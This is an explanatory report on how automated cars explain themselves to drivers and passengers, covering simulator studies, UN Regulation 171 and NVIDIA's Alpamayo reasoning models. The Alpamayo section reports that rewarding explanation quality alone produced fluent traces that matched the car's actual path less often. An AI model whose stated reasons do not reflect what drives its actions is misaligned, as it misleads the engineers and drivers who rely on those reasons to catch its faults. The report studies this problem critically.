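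Now suppose the car detects the pedestrian but its planner still does not brake. A blue box appears at three seconds. A driver who could see only the boxes would reasonably expect the car to stop, and could lose the remaining 0.9 seconds waiting for it. Only the unchanged green line would show that the car was not going to stop.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the study's takeover rate. A driver who touched the brake just before the collision counted as successful, because the simulator skipped the rest of the event. For hidden hazards, lead times averaged very roughly 0.6 seconds, no more than the car in this example needs to stop. So some of the takeovers counted as successful would probably have ended in a collision.

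### Showing how uncertain the system is

The displays in that study showed what the car had detected and planned, but not how sure it was. Other researchers have tried to warn drivers by showing the system's uncertainty. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes two such experiments from 2013. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed an uncertain-looking face in unclear situations, and drivers had more time to spare before a collision. Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty on a scale of seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars resumed control faster than drivers who didn't, even though they spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks.

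Kunze and colleagues used an animated heartbeat in their own experiment, published in 2019. Thirty-four people did a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph through varying fog. For some participants, the instrument cluster showed a heart that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 times in thick fog. Near the end, in thick fog, the car prompted the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

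Drivers with the heartbeat handled this better. At the closest point they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not respond significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from being better prepared. As the fog thickened, they had looked at the road more and trusted the car less. Drivers without the heartbeat could see the same fog, but their trust did not change with it. Drivers seem to have learned from the heartbeat that fog was a problem for the car's sensors, which they had not worked out for themselves.

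However, drivers with the display reported more effort and spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the heart rather than at the road or the tablet.

The car announced this failure, though. The researchers also tied the heartbeat directly to the density of the fog, not to the likelihood of an error, and the failure came when the fog was thickest. The experiment therefore shows that drivers make good use of an uncertainty signal that is high at the right moment, but it cannot show what happens when the car fails on a clear day with the heart beating at 50.

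Displays of a system's uncertainty fail when the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. A perception system can classify a shadow as an obstacle with 97% confidence, and a display based on that number will indicate that all is well. When the system misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection to assign a confidence to. A low uncertainty reading can do harm in these cases because people use it to decide when they can look away.

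Let *a* be the share of the car's misses for which the display shows high uncertainty. Let *h* be the chance that the driver catches a miss when the display shows high uncertainty, *l* the chance when it shows low uncertainty, and *c* the chance with no display. The display helps only if *ah* + (1 − *a*)*l* > *c*, which means *a* > (*c* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*). Suppose drivers catch 85% of misses without a display, 95% when it shows high uncertainty and 60% when it shows low uncertainty. The display then has to flag more than 71% of misses to help. If it flags only half, drivers catch about 78% of misses, fewer than they would without it. These figures are invented, and *l* may not fall so far in practice. Drivers in Helldin's study looked away for longer with the bars, but drivers in Kunze's did less of their tablet task even when the heartbeat was slow.

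More recently, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) studied how displaying uncertain trajectory predictions affects trust, situation awareness and mental load, in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Such a display can direct the driver's attention to a particular part of the scene, which a single heartbeat can't do, but it still depends on the system detecting where its predictions are uncertain. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers.

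### What the car must tell the driver by law

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The UN's vehicle standards apply in the European Union, the UK and Japan, but not to assisted driving in the United States, according to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025), from the European Transport Safety Council. The original version, which took effect in September 2024 and appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the system to inform or warn the driver about:

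- whether it is active or on stand-by
- a manoeuvre that is under way or that it intends to make
- anything the driver needs to do
- a limit of the system that it detects it has reached or is approaching
- a failure that it has detected

The list covers status, warnings and notice of manoeuvres, but not reasons. Under the regulation, the system may propose a manoeuvre only if there is a "justifiable reason" for it, but the car does not have to tell the driver the reason. The closest thing to a requirement for explanations is a general rule that messages encourage the driver to understand the system's "intended control outputs", which means what the car will do, not why.

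Even the requirement to give notice of manoeuvres does not cover braking in lane, because the regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A car that brakes for a shadow therefore does not have to give notice under this rule, though the carmaker must keep the braking manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic.

The car must display the speed limit it has perceived. The driver can compare this with the road signs, just as drivers in the simulator could compare boxes with pedestrians. No rule requires the car to display the other vehicles or people it has perceived. A carmaker that adds such a display also has to consider where to put it, because when the car monitors whether the driver is watching the road, the dashboard does not count as somewhere the driver needs to look. A driver who looks at it for five seconds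 must get a warning to look up. A head-up display avoids some of this problem.

Later amendments have extended what these cars may do. The first set took effect on 26 September 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). It made it possible for the system to start manoeuvres by itself and to skip requests to put hands on the wheel, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) mentions no duty to give reasons. The introduction still says that the system must provide enough information for the driver to supervise it. A second set followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative objected to the draft of this second set because its extensions to hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might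 bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

The original version already stated that system-initiated manoeuvres need at least three seconds' notice where possible. That is how long Bairy and colleagues predicted people need to act on a very short message, but it leaves little time to check whether the manoeuvre is a good idea.

The regulation requires the car to report only the failures and limits that it detects, and no rule could make it report undetected ones as they happen. Carmakers must document any declared limit that the system cannot detect and satisfy the approval authority that the limit does not make the system unsafe. They must also give drivers free, non-technical information about what the system can and cannot do. A driver who has read this information may know that the car can miss a pedestrian, but must still notice when that happens.

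## What wrong or very detailed explanations do to drivers and passengers

In most driver-assistance experiments, the messages are true because the researchers write them to fit the scene. A real car generates its messages with imperfect software, so some will be wrong even when the driving is right. For example, a car might brake correctly for a pedestrian but announce a cyclist. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how such mistakes affect people's opinion of a car that drives well.

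They recruited 232 people across the United States, with an average age of 24, to watch short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine traffic scenes, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or an object falling off the vehicle in front. They saw every scene three times. The car drove identically each time, but the message on its dashboard, which a voice also read out, changed:

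- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
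|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between the columns are statistically significant. People predictably disliked wrong explanations, but they also lost confidence in the driving, even though it had not changed. Kaufman and colleagues had not expected the loss of confidence. They think people connect how well a car explains itself with how well it drives, so poor explanations could put people off a car that drives perfectly.

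Whether those people were making a mistake depends on what produces the message. If it comes straight from the perception system, the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. It may expect the pedestrian to move at a cyclist's speed, so a passenger would be right to trust its driving a little less. But if a separate program writes the messages, a wrong one is mainly evidence about that program. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching, and the researchers had in fact written the errors themselves. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a display could reassure riders that the car can drive well even when its explanation is wrong, but they note that this would mislead riders if the explanation and driving systems are connected.

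The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because participants watched the same scene three times with only the message changed and had nothing else to base a different rating on. Perhaps for the same reason, they later rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability. The errors had little effect on participants' general trust in self-driving cars, measured before and after the experiment. The only significant change was that participants felt they understood less well why such cars make their decisions.

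Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the description of the action right before the reason, but their experiment doesn't really support this. Getting the reason wrong lowered confidence in the driving by 1.5 points, and getting the action wrong as well lowered it by another 0.8. No version paired a wrong description of the action with a right reason, so the experiment can't show how much harm a wrong description does by itself. The researchers leave that to future work.

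### How danger and difficulty changed the effect

Some errors would have been more serious than others if the car had acted on them. If a car going straight announces a left turn, for example, actually turning might take it off its route or cause a crash. Among the messages with a wrong action, those describing one that would have caused a crash lowered satisfaction and confidence in the driving by about half a point more than the others. The extra drop in comfort was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although the paper's discussion describes people as "far less comfortable".

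Participants also rated how dangerous each scene was and how difficult it would be to drive in. For each extra point of danger, comfort fell by 0.43 points and the share of people willing to rely on the car fell by about 7 percentage points. But each extra point of difficulty raised that share by about 6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people doubt their own driving in difficult scenes and would rather let the car drive.

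The effect of a wrong reason on comfort also depended on danger and difficulty. Each extra point of danger narrowed the gap in comfort between the accurate message and the wrong reason by 0.43 points, and each extra point of difficulty widened it by 0.26. People may already be uneasy in a dangerous scene, so their comfort has less room to fall when the reason is wrong. When the action was wrong too, neither danger nor difficulty made a significant difference to comfort.

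These opposite effects are uncertain, because the analysis covered only 24 scenes and people mostly rated the same scenes as both dangerous and difficult (the correlation was 0.69). A statistical model has trouble separating two factors this closely correlated, and can give them opposite signs when neither has much effect of its own. Some other evidence suggests that danger matters, though. *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues in which trust was highest with a full explanation in low-risk scenes and with no explanation in high-risk ones.

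### Vague explanations that hide errors

A car can avoid giving wrong explanations by giving vague ones. If it announces a "road user", nobody will notice that it has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, put 39 people in virtual-reality headsets to compare vague and specific explanations. Each person took three rides in a simulated Level 4 car, which obeyed the rules and avoided collisions every time:

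- **Vague:** the car called traffic lights "traffic sign", pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved "vehicle".
- **Specific, few errors:** the car named things exactly, and 1 of its 22 explanations was wrong. It called a car a van.
- **Specific, many errors:** 12 of its 24 explanations were wrong. In one, it announced that it was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

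Passengers could not take control. They pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe, and after each ride they answered questions on seven-point scales. The vague ride was longer than the others, so the table gives button presses per minute.

| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
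| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per minute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

On the ride with many errors, passengers were more anxious than on either other ride, and felt less safe than on the ride with few errors. Their wish to take over was stronger than on the vague ride, but not significantly stronger than on the ride with few errors. Each kind of explanation had its own route through the same simulated town, so the routes may account for some of the differences.

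People felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific explanations that contained one error (averages of 4.89 and 4.93). The abstract of the preprint, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), stated that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the journal version dropped that claim.

### Is it a paradox?

The "transparency paradox" in the title is the worry that details which help engineers and remote operators may upset passengers by revealing small errors. The preprint's conclusion also suggests that, beyond some threshold, more transparency means more anxiety. But the two rides with specific explanations were equally transparent and differed only in the number of errors. When there was just one error, specific explanations caused no more anxiety than vague ones. People understandably became anxious when they found out that the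 car often misidentified things.

Suppose a passenger wants to know whether a car misidentifies 5% of what it sees or 50%. A wrong explanation is ten times as likely from the worse car (0.5/0.05), and a right one is about half as likely (0.5/0.95). If two of the first four explanations are wrong, the odds that this is the worse car rise about 28-fold (10² × 0.53²). Vague explanations don't change these odds, so a passenger who feels equally safe in both cars because of them is badly informed.

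On this reading, specific explanations helped people assess the car even though they made the ride less pleasant. This fits the findings that anxiety rose and the feeling of safety fell when there were more errors to discover. Passengers also noticed the errors, since 25 of the 39 called the explanations implausible on the ride with more errors, compared with 3 on the ride with few.

Passengers also seem to have watched the road more closely when there were many errors. The researchers compared passengers' gaze with that of one researcher, who had watched the lane ahead and the road users that mattered. Passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with many errors, at an average distance of 3.2, compared with 7.7 on the ride with few errors. The paper's discussion mistakenly says that gaze diverged more with many errors. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept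 watching the road to make sure that the car was making the right decisions. A supervising driver should watch the road this way in an unreliable car, though comparing gaze with a single researcher's is a crude test.

If passengers wanted to take over because they discovered faults, that wish should have risen sharply between one error and twelve, but the rise was not significant. The detail in the explanations may have caused it instead. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, had already reported the same averages for the vague ride and the ride with few errors, and found a significant difference in the wish to take over (p = 0.037). They suggested that details let passengers predict and judge the car's actions, and so notice when they would have driven differently. Passengers would then be assessing the car's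 driving style rather than its faults. However, the difference would not be significant after the correction for three comparisons that the later paper used (0.037 × 3 ≈ 0.11).

A bigger problem for this reading is that the car never did anything wrong, as in Koo's and Du's experiments. Passengers who wished to take over wanted to replace correct driving with their own. They may have gained a more accurate mental model of the car's perception, but they didn't get better at judging its responses, because every response was right. To test their judgement, the researchers would have needed to include some bad manoeuvres and count how many people spotted with each kind of explanation.

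### Why comfort is a misleading sign

One passenger preferred the vague explanations because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car seemed to understand more because its explanations made fewer specific claims. A company that chose its messages for passengers' comfort would therefore use vague ones in the car whose faults people most need to know about. Brandt and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* that badly chosen explanations can cause overtrust and complacency.

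Passengers in a Level 4 car can't intervene, so it may be reasonable not to tell them that the system mistook a van for a car, as long as somebody else is told. But they still have to decide whether to ride again, and they may need to know about such errors to do so.

Comfort can also change when the system doesn't. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days. Graphics on the videos marked road users and predicted whether pedestrians would cross. They were produced by real software and included its mistakes. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, although people had mixed reactions to the inconsistent markings. The software presumably hadn't improved by the third day. Viewers may have learned that most of the mistakes were harmless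 or just got used to them, and we can't tell which from higher trust ratings. In the same group's 2024 study, 22 people uploaded videos of traffic that they thought would be hard for a self-driving car. Similar graphics raised their self-rated situation awareness but did not significantly change their trust.

In all these studies, people could compare what the car had detected with the road. Where they can't, wrong explanations may not make them uneasy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of chatbot-style language models, cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which users saw one explanation at a time. Those users rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

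### When the driving and the explanation don't match

Kaufman's and Omeiza's experiments both included cases where the car drove correctly but gave a wrong explanation. Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian and displays "Cyclist crossing". The driver should let it brake, because braking is right whether the person in the road is walking or cycling. A wrong label changes what the driver should do only when the object it names and the object actually there call for different responses.

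The driver should remember a wrong explanation even when the car acted correctly. Moving off at a green light is right, but a car that reads the green light as switched off may later make the same mistake with a red one. If such messages are repeatedly wrong, the driver should watch that kind of situation more closely and stop treating the messages as evidence of what the car has detected.

Suppose the car displays "Overtaking cyclist" and passes half a metre from the cyclist's elbow. The explanation is true, but it doesn't justify such a dangerous pass, and the driver should steer away or brake. The explanation also shows that the car detected the cyclist, so the fault is probably in its path planning, and the driver should expect close passes even in good light and clear weather.

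There is much less evidence on how people react to bad driving. Kaufman and colleagues dropped three scenes from their analysis because the car sped, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly. Ratings of those scenes with accurate messages would have shown whether a good explanation makes bad driving look better. It might well, since accurate messages raised people's confidence in good driving. *Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, a University of Washington thesis, does study failures, including perception and planning errors. It concludes from a simulator experiment that fixed alerts are not enough to help people adjust their trust in safety-critical events.

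When both the driving and the explanation are wrong, the explanation can still help the driver if it accurately reports what the car detected. For example, if the car brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge and displays "Obstacle ahead", the driver can check the road, see that there is no obstacle, and override the braking.

The message might instead be "Slowing for traffic ahead", a separate program's guess at the likely reason. There is traffic 200 metres ahead, moving freely, so a driver who checks only whether the message is true will accept the braking. The driver should also check whether that traffic justifies braking this hard. It doesn't, so either the car braked too hard for the traffic or the message omits the real cause. The driver can't tell which, and so has learned nothing reliable about when the car will brake like this again.

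## Systems that learn to write reasons for what they do

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the car's messages by hand. A program can also learn to write such messages from examples of people explaining what they do. An early such program explained moves in an arcade game, and newer ones write a few sentences about the traffic and then plan a car's path.

### Reasons recorded from Frogger players

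In the game Frogger, a player moves a frog one step at a time across a busy road and then across a river, where it has to jump from log to log. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built a program that explains such moves in the words a human player might use. They did this in four steps:

1. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move. During the pause, the player explained the move aloud and software turned the speech into text.
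2. The players corrected the text, both during the game and afterwards while watching a replay. This produced over 2,000 moves with explanations.
3. The researchers turned each game position into a string of symbols for the squares of the board, and added the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
4. They trained a neural network, of a kind common in machine translation, to turn the symbols into the player's explanation.

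The network then writes its own rationale for a new position and move. The researchers trained two versions. One received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog and wrote short rationales such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The other received the whole board and wrote longer rationales that mentioned plans. For a step to the right, it wrote "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react to cars from either side.

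In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves. Each move came with a rationale from the network, the best human explanation of that move, and a human explanation picked at random. Participants rated how far they agreed that each rationale:

- made them confident in the character's ability to do its task
- looked like the work of a human
- adequately justified the move
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did

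The network's rationales scored well above the random ones on all four qualities, and below the best human ones. Random rationales are easy to outscore because they usually describe some other situation.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions. Forty-eight had more confidence in the agent when it gave detailed rationales, and 15 preferred the short ones. Most also preferred the detailed style for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Many liked the signs of long-term planning. One said that knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them".

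The rationales can't do this because they don't come from a plan. The network learned from human commentary what people tend to say in such positions. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal how the agent decided. In their studies, the moves that people rated came from human players rather than an agent, so anyone who used the rationales to build a mental model would have learned how people play Frogger.

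The detailed version, which people preferred, could also be the less faithful one. The researchers had found that a program learned Frogger well from a small window around the frog. If the detailed version explained that program's moves, it could cite a truck on the far side of the board that the program never received as input.

### Reasons tied to the controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues tried to connect a car's written explanations to how it decided to drive. They called an explanation "introspective" if it drew on the workings of the network controlling the car, and a "rationalization" if it drew only on that network's output. Their controller turned video into acceleration and changes of course, giving more weight to some parts of the image than to others. To make the explanations introspective, the researchers trained a second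 network to write them while giving weight to the same parts of the image as the controller. If the controller gave weight to a traffic light and none to a pedestrian, the explanation should be about the light.

This improves on the Frogger method, but it only links the regions the two networks attend to. The text could still describe a van as parked when the controller had reacted to its brake lights. The wording again came from people. The researchers trained the system on BDD-X, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes as a small set of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour.

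### One model that writes and drives

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model for driving, which means it takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. It also takes in the car's recent movement and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. In most of NVIDIA's tests it used two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The trajectory has 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

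The model always processes images first, then movement, then the reasoning trace, and finally the trajectory. It generates each output from everything that comes before it. A language model writes the trace, and a smaller network called the action expert then produces the trajectory. The action expert starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, and refines them over several rounds. A formula turns these values into positions. It updates the speed using *v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + 0.1*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the acceleration during a tenth of a second.

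Because the trace comes before the trajectory, it can influence the car's path, whereas the Frogger rationales could not influence the actions they explained. But the action expert receives the language model's internal record of the images, the movement and the trace, so it could plan from the images without using the text. Independent researchers have tested whether it does.

In one of NVIDIA's examples, the car reaches a junction where every driver must stop. The trace gives the stop sign and oncoming traffic as the reasons for slowing and stopping, and adds that a black SUV and a white pickup truck in the junction make it necessary to yield. It ends, "After stopping, ego accelerates and continues straight, maintaining lane position." ("Ego" is engineers' jargon for the car itself.) The model's trajectory yields to the vehicles that entered the junction first. A trajectory that fits this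 trace might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Time | Acceleration | Speed | Total distance | Matching part of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | −2 m/s² | 6 m/s falling to 0 | 9 m | Slowing and stopping |
| 3–4.4 s | 0 | 0 | 9 m | Yielding |
| 4.4–6.4 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0 rising to 3 m/s | 12 m | Accelerating straight ahead |

A person or a program can check that these numbers match the actions in the trace, but can't tell from the numbers whether the car waited for the SUV, for the pickup, or only because of the sign.

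### Labelling 700,000 clips

The model learned to write its traces from NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, which contains 700,000 video segments, each with a trace. The researchers built it because they found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to specify an action. Others gave reasons irrelevant to the action, such as sunny weather. Others cited events from later in the clip, which teaches a model to cite events it could not yet have observed.

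For the new dataset, human annotators worked as follows:

1. They started from a clip in which the car does something definite, such as yielding to a pedestrian, and a marked moment just before it. For most reactions this was half a second before the car began to respond.
2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, they listed the things that might affect the driving, such as a traffic light or a cyclist.
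3. They then watched the next six seconds and discarded the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise they chose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each.
4. They wrote a trace that explained the decision using the things listed in step 2, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

A second annotator checked every trace, and auditors rechecked 10% to 20% of them. One of their rules was to prefer the immediate cause, so if the car stops behind another car at a red light, the trace should cite the car in front rather than the light.

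Human-checked traces are meant to make up about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software found the moments when a car's movement changed, and large models such as GPT-5 wrote the traces by a similar procedure. The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade traces through true-or-false questions, and its verdicts matched human ones 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was probably grading some of its own writing.

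The rules should make the traces easier to check against the road than advice to be cautious would be. But the reasons in them are guesses by an annotator or another model about why a driver braked, whereas the Frogger players explained their own moves. The training therefore teaches the model to write plausible reasons, but does not ensure that they reflect its own planning.

Discarding unsafe clips makes sense for teaching a model to drive, but it also means that the human-written traces nearly always explain good driving. The model therefore gets little practice in writing a trace that would alert a reader to a mistake.

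### Rewarding text that matches the path

After learning from these examples, the model still sometimes cited things that weren't in the scene, or acted differently from what it wrote. At one stop sign, its trace described stopping and then accelerating, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA's researchers tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same scene, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

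- **Reasoning:** another large model compares the trace with the reference trace for that clip and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** a program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the actions described in the trace. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match. It is 0 if they don't, or if the program can't interpret the trace.
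- **Trajectory quality:** the model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average reward, *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. Its weight in training is proportional to exp(*βA*ᵢ), where *β* sets how strongly training favours the better attempts. With *β* = 1, an attempt whose text and path agree gets about 2.7 times the weight of an otherwise equal attempt in which they disagree.

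The researchers added the rewards one at a time:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Average distance from the human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + consistency reward | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row matters most to anyone who wants to judge a car by its explanations. When the researchers rewarded only the reasoning, its grades rose by almost half, but the car's path matched the reasoning less often than before. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved in every way. *Alpamayo-R1* describes the result as fluent explanations that fail to translate into coherent actions.

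The consistency reward solved much of this problem, although we should expect some of the gain because the researchers rewarded the same kind of match that they measured. If the score is the average of the ones and zeros, about one trace in six still failed the check after the full training. The paper's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from the third row, before the researchers added the safety reward. They ran this experiment on a version with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than the models NVIDIA later released.

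The consistency check also tests only the action stated in an explanation, not the cause. "Slowing for the cyclist" passes if the car slows, even if the model was responding to a van. The reasoning grade could penalise the mention of a cyclist, but only if the reference trace gave a different cause. Neither reward depends on which object made the model slow down.

### Whether writing reasons improved the driving

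To find out whether the traces helped, the researchers trained otherwise similar models to output only a trajectory, a trajectory with short action labels, or a trajectory with a full trace. Each model proposed six trajectories for a recorded scene. The score was the average distance, over the next six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter models when they also received the route:

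| Output | Held-out clips | Challenging clips |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Action labels and trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Trace and trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

NVIDIA reports a 12% improvement on challenging clips. About half of it (0.066 of 0.126 m) came from writing action labels, which contain no reasons. The full traces produced the other half, but they also gave the model more computation before it chose a path, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better reasons from that of more computation.

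The researchers also had the model drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult 20-second scenes. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the trajectory-only model, and had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 4%. The paper reports these as reductions of 35% and 25%. Each figure is uncertain by two to three percentage points, so the difference in close encounters could easily be due to chance. In a road test, the model drove a car through city traffic without human intervention, but the paper does not report how far.

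### Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super

NVIDIA has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1 and released a version with 10 billion parameters. This version takes input from four cameras and uses only 0.4 seconds of history, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). In March 2026 the company announced Alpamayo 1.5, which added reinforcement learning to the released model. The new version can also answer questions about a scene and follow instructions such as "turn left in 200m", according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). Its training data included 3 million traces.

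Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August 2026, with 34 billion parameters and about 3.7 million traces, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). It can use up to seven cameras covering all sides of the car, and it can output its plan as a label such as "yield".

The fact sheet NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists simulator scores of 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50 for the three models, which suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 drove nearly twice as well as Alpamayo 1. But NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) gives Alpamayo 1.5 a score of just 0.81 on a test with the same number of scenes as Alpamayo 1's. The higher scores come from a later evaluation. The results make more sense when grouped by test:

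| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 910 scenes (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.81 | – |
| Simulator, 913 scenes (higher is better) | – | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Distance from human path, 937 clips | 1.22 m | 1.11 m | – |
| Distance from human path, 1,434 clips | – | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Reasoning benchmark (higher is better) | – | 0.414 | 0.433 |

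Each new model improved only modestly on the one before. The final model had more than three times as many parameters as its predecessor, but the distance from the human path barely changed.

The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the reasoning benchmark, higher than both Alpamayo models. GPT-5.5 was not driving a car, so a high score does not show that a model's text describes what controls a car.

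Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw boxes around the objects its answers mention, a more promising addition for assessment. NVIDIA compared these boxes with human-approved ones by dividing the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. Alpamayo 2 Super averaged 0.71, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model of similar size, averaged 0.17. Like the boxes on a driver's display, these let a reviewer check what the model has detected, but they don't prove that a boxed object affected the trajectory.

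Alpamayo 2 Super can also write traces for recorded clips, which developers can use to train other models. By default it receives the path that the car went on to take, so these traces are rationalizations in Kim's sense. They scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL. (The company prints the same two numbers for a separate test of question answering, so one pair may be a copying error.)

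### Who the text is for

NVIDIA intends the traces mainly for engineers. It lists nine audiences for the models, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, data-labelling teams and safety engineers, but not drivers or accident investigators. It does mention spoken reasons and answers to passengers' questions as possible uses. It is also aiming at Level 4 cars.

The traces are supposed to help engineers locate faults. Suppose a car drives into a construction barrier. If the trace doesn't mention the barrier, the model may have failed to detect it or to recognise that it mattered. If the trace describes moving right to avoid the barrier but the trajectory goes straight on, the fault is probably in how the model generated the trajectory. An engineer can spend hours or days replaying the recording and testing these ideas. An investigator could use a trace in the same way, but the diagnosis always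 depends on the trace being faithful.

The trace at the stop sign would be too long for a supervising driver to read in time. At four words a second, its 42 words would take over ten seconds to read, but the trajectory it explains lasts 6.4 seconds.

The model that writes the trace may not be the one driving the car. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers train a smaller model on a teacher's outputs, a process called distillation, and put the smaller model in the car. In August 2026 the company expected the first production vehicles with such models around the end of the year or early in 2027. If an engineer asks the teacher to explain something the smaller model did, the answer is a guess about a different model, even if it reads well.

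### What writing the text costs in time

NVIDIA timed Alpamayo-R1 on a high-end workstation graphics card. The trace in this test was 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.4 ms |
| Processing the input | 16.5 ms |
| Writing the trace | 70 ms |
| Generating the trajectory | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

Writing the trace took about 70 milliseconds, or about 70% of the total time. A car at 110 km/h travels about two metres in that time, which is a small drawback if the trace leads to a better path. But the researchers treat 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, and at 1.75 milliseconds per token, a longer trace would exceed it. The trace at the stop sign probably needs about 50 tokens, which would bring the total to around 116 milliseconds.

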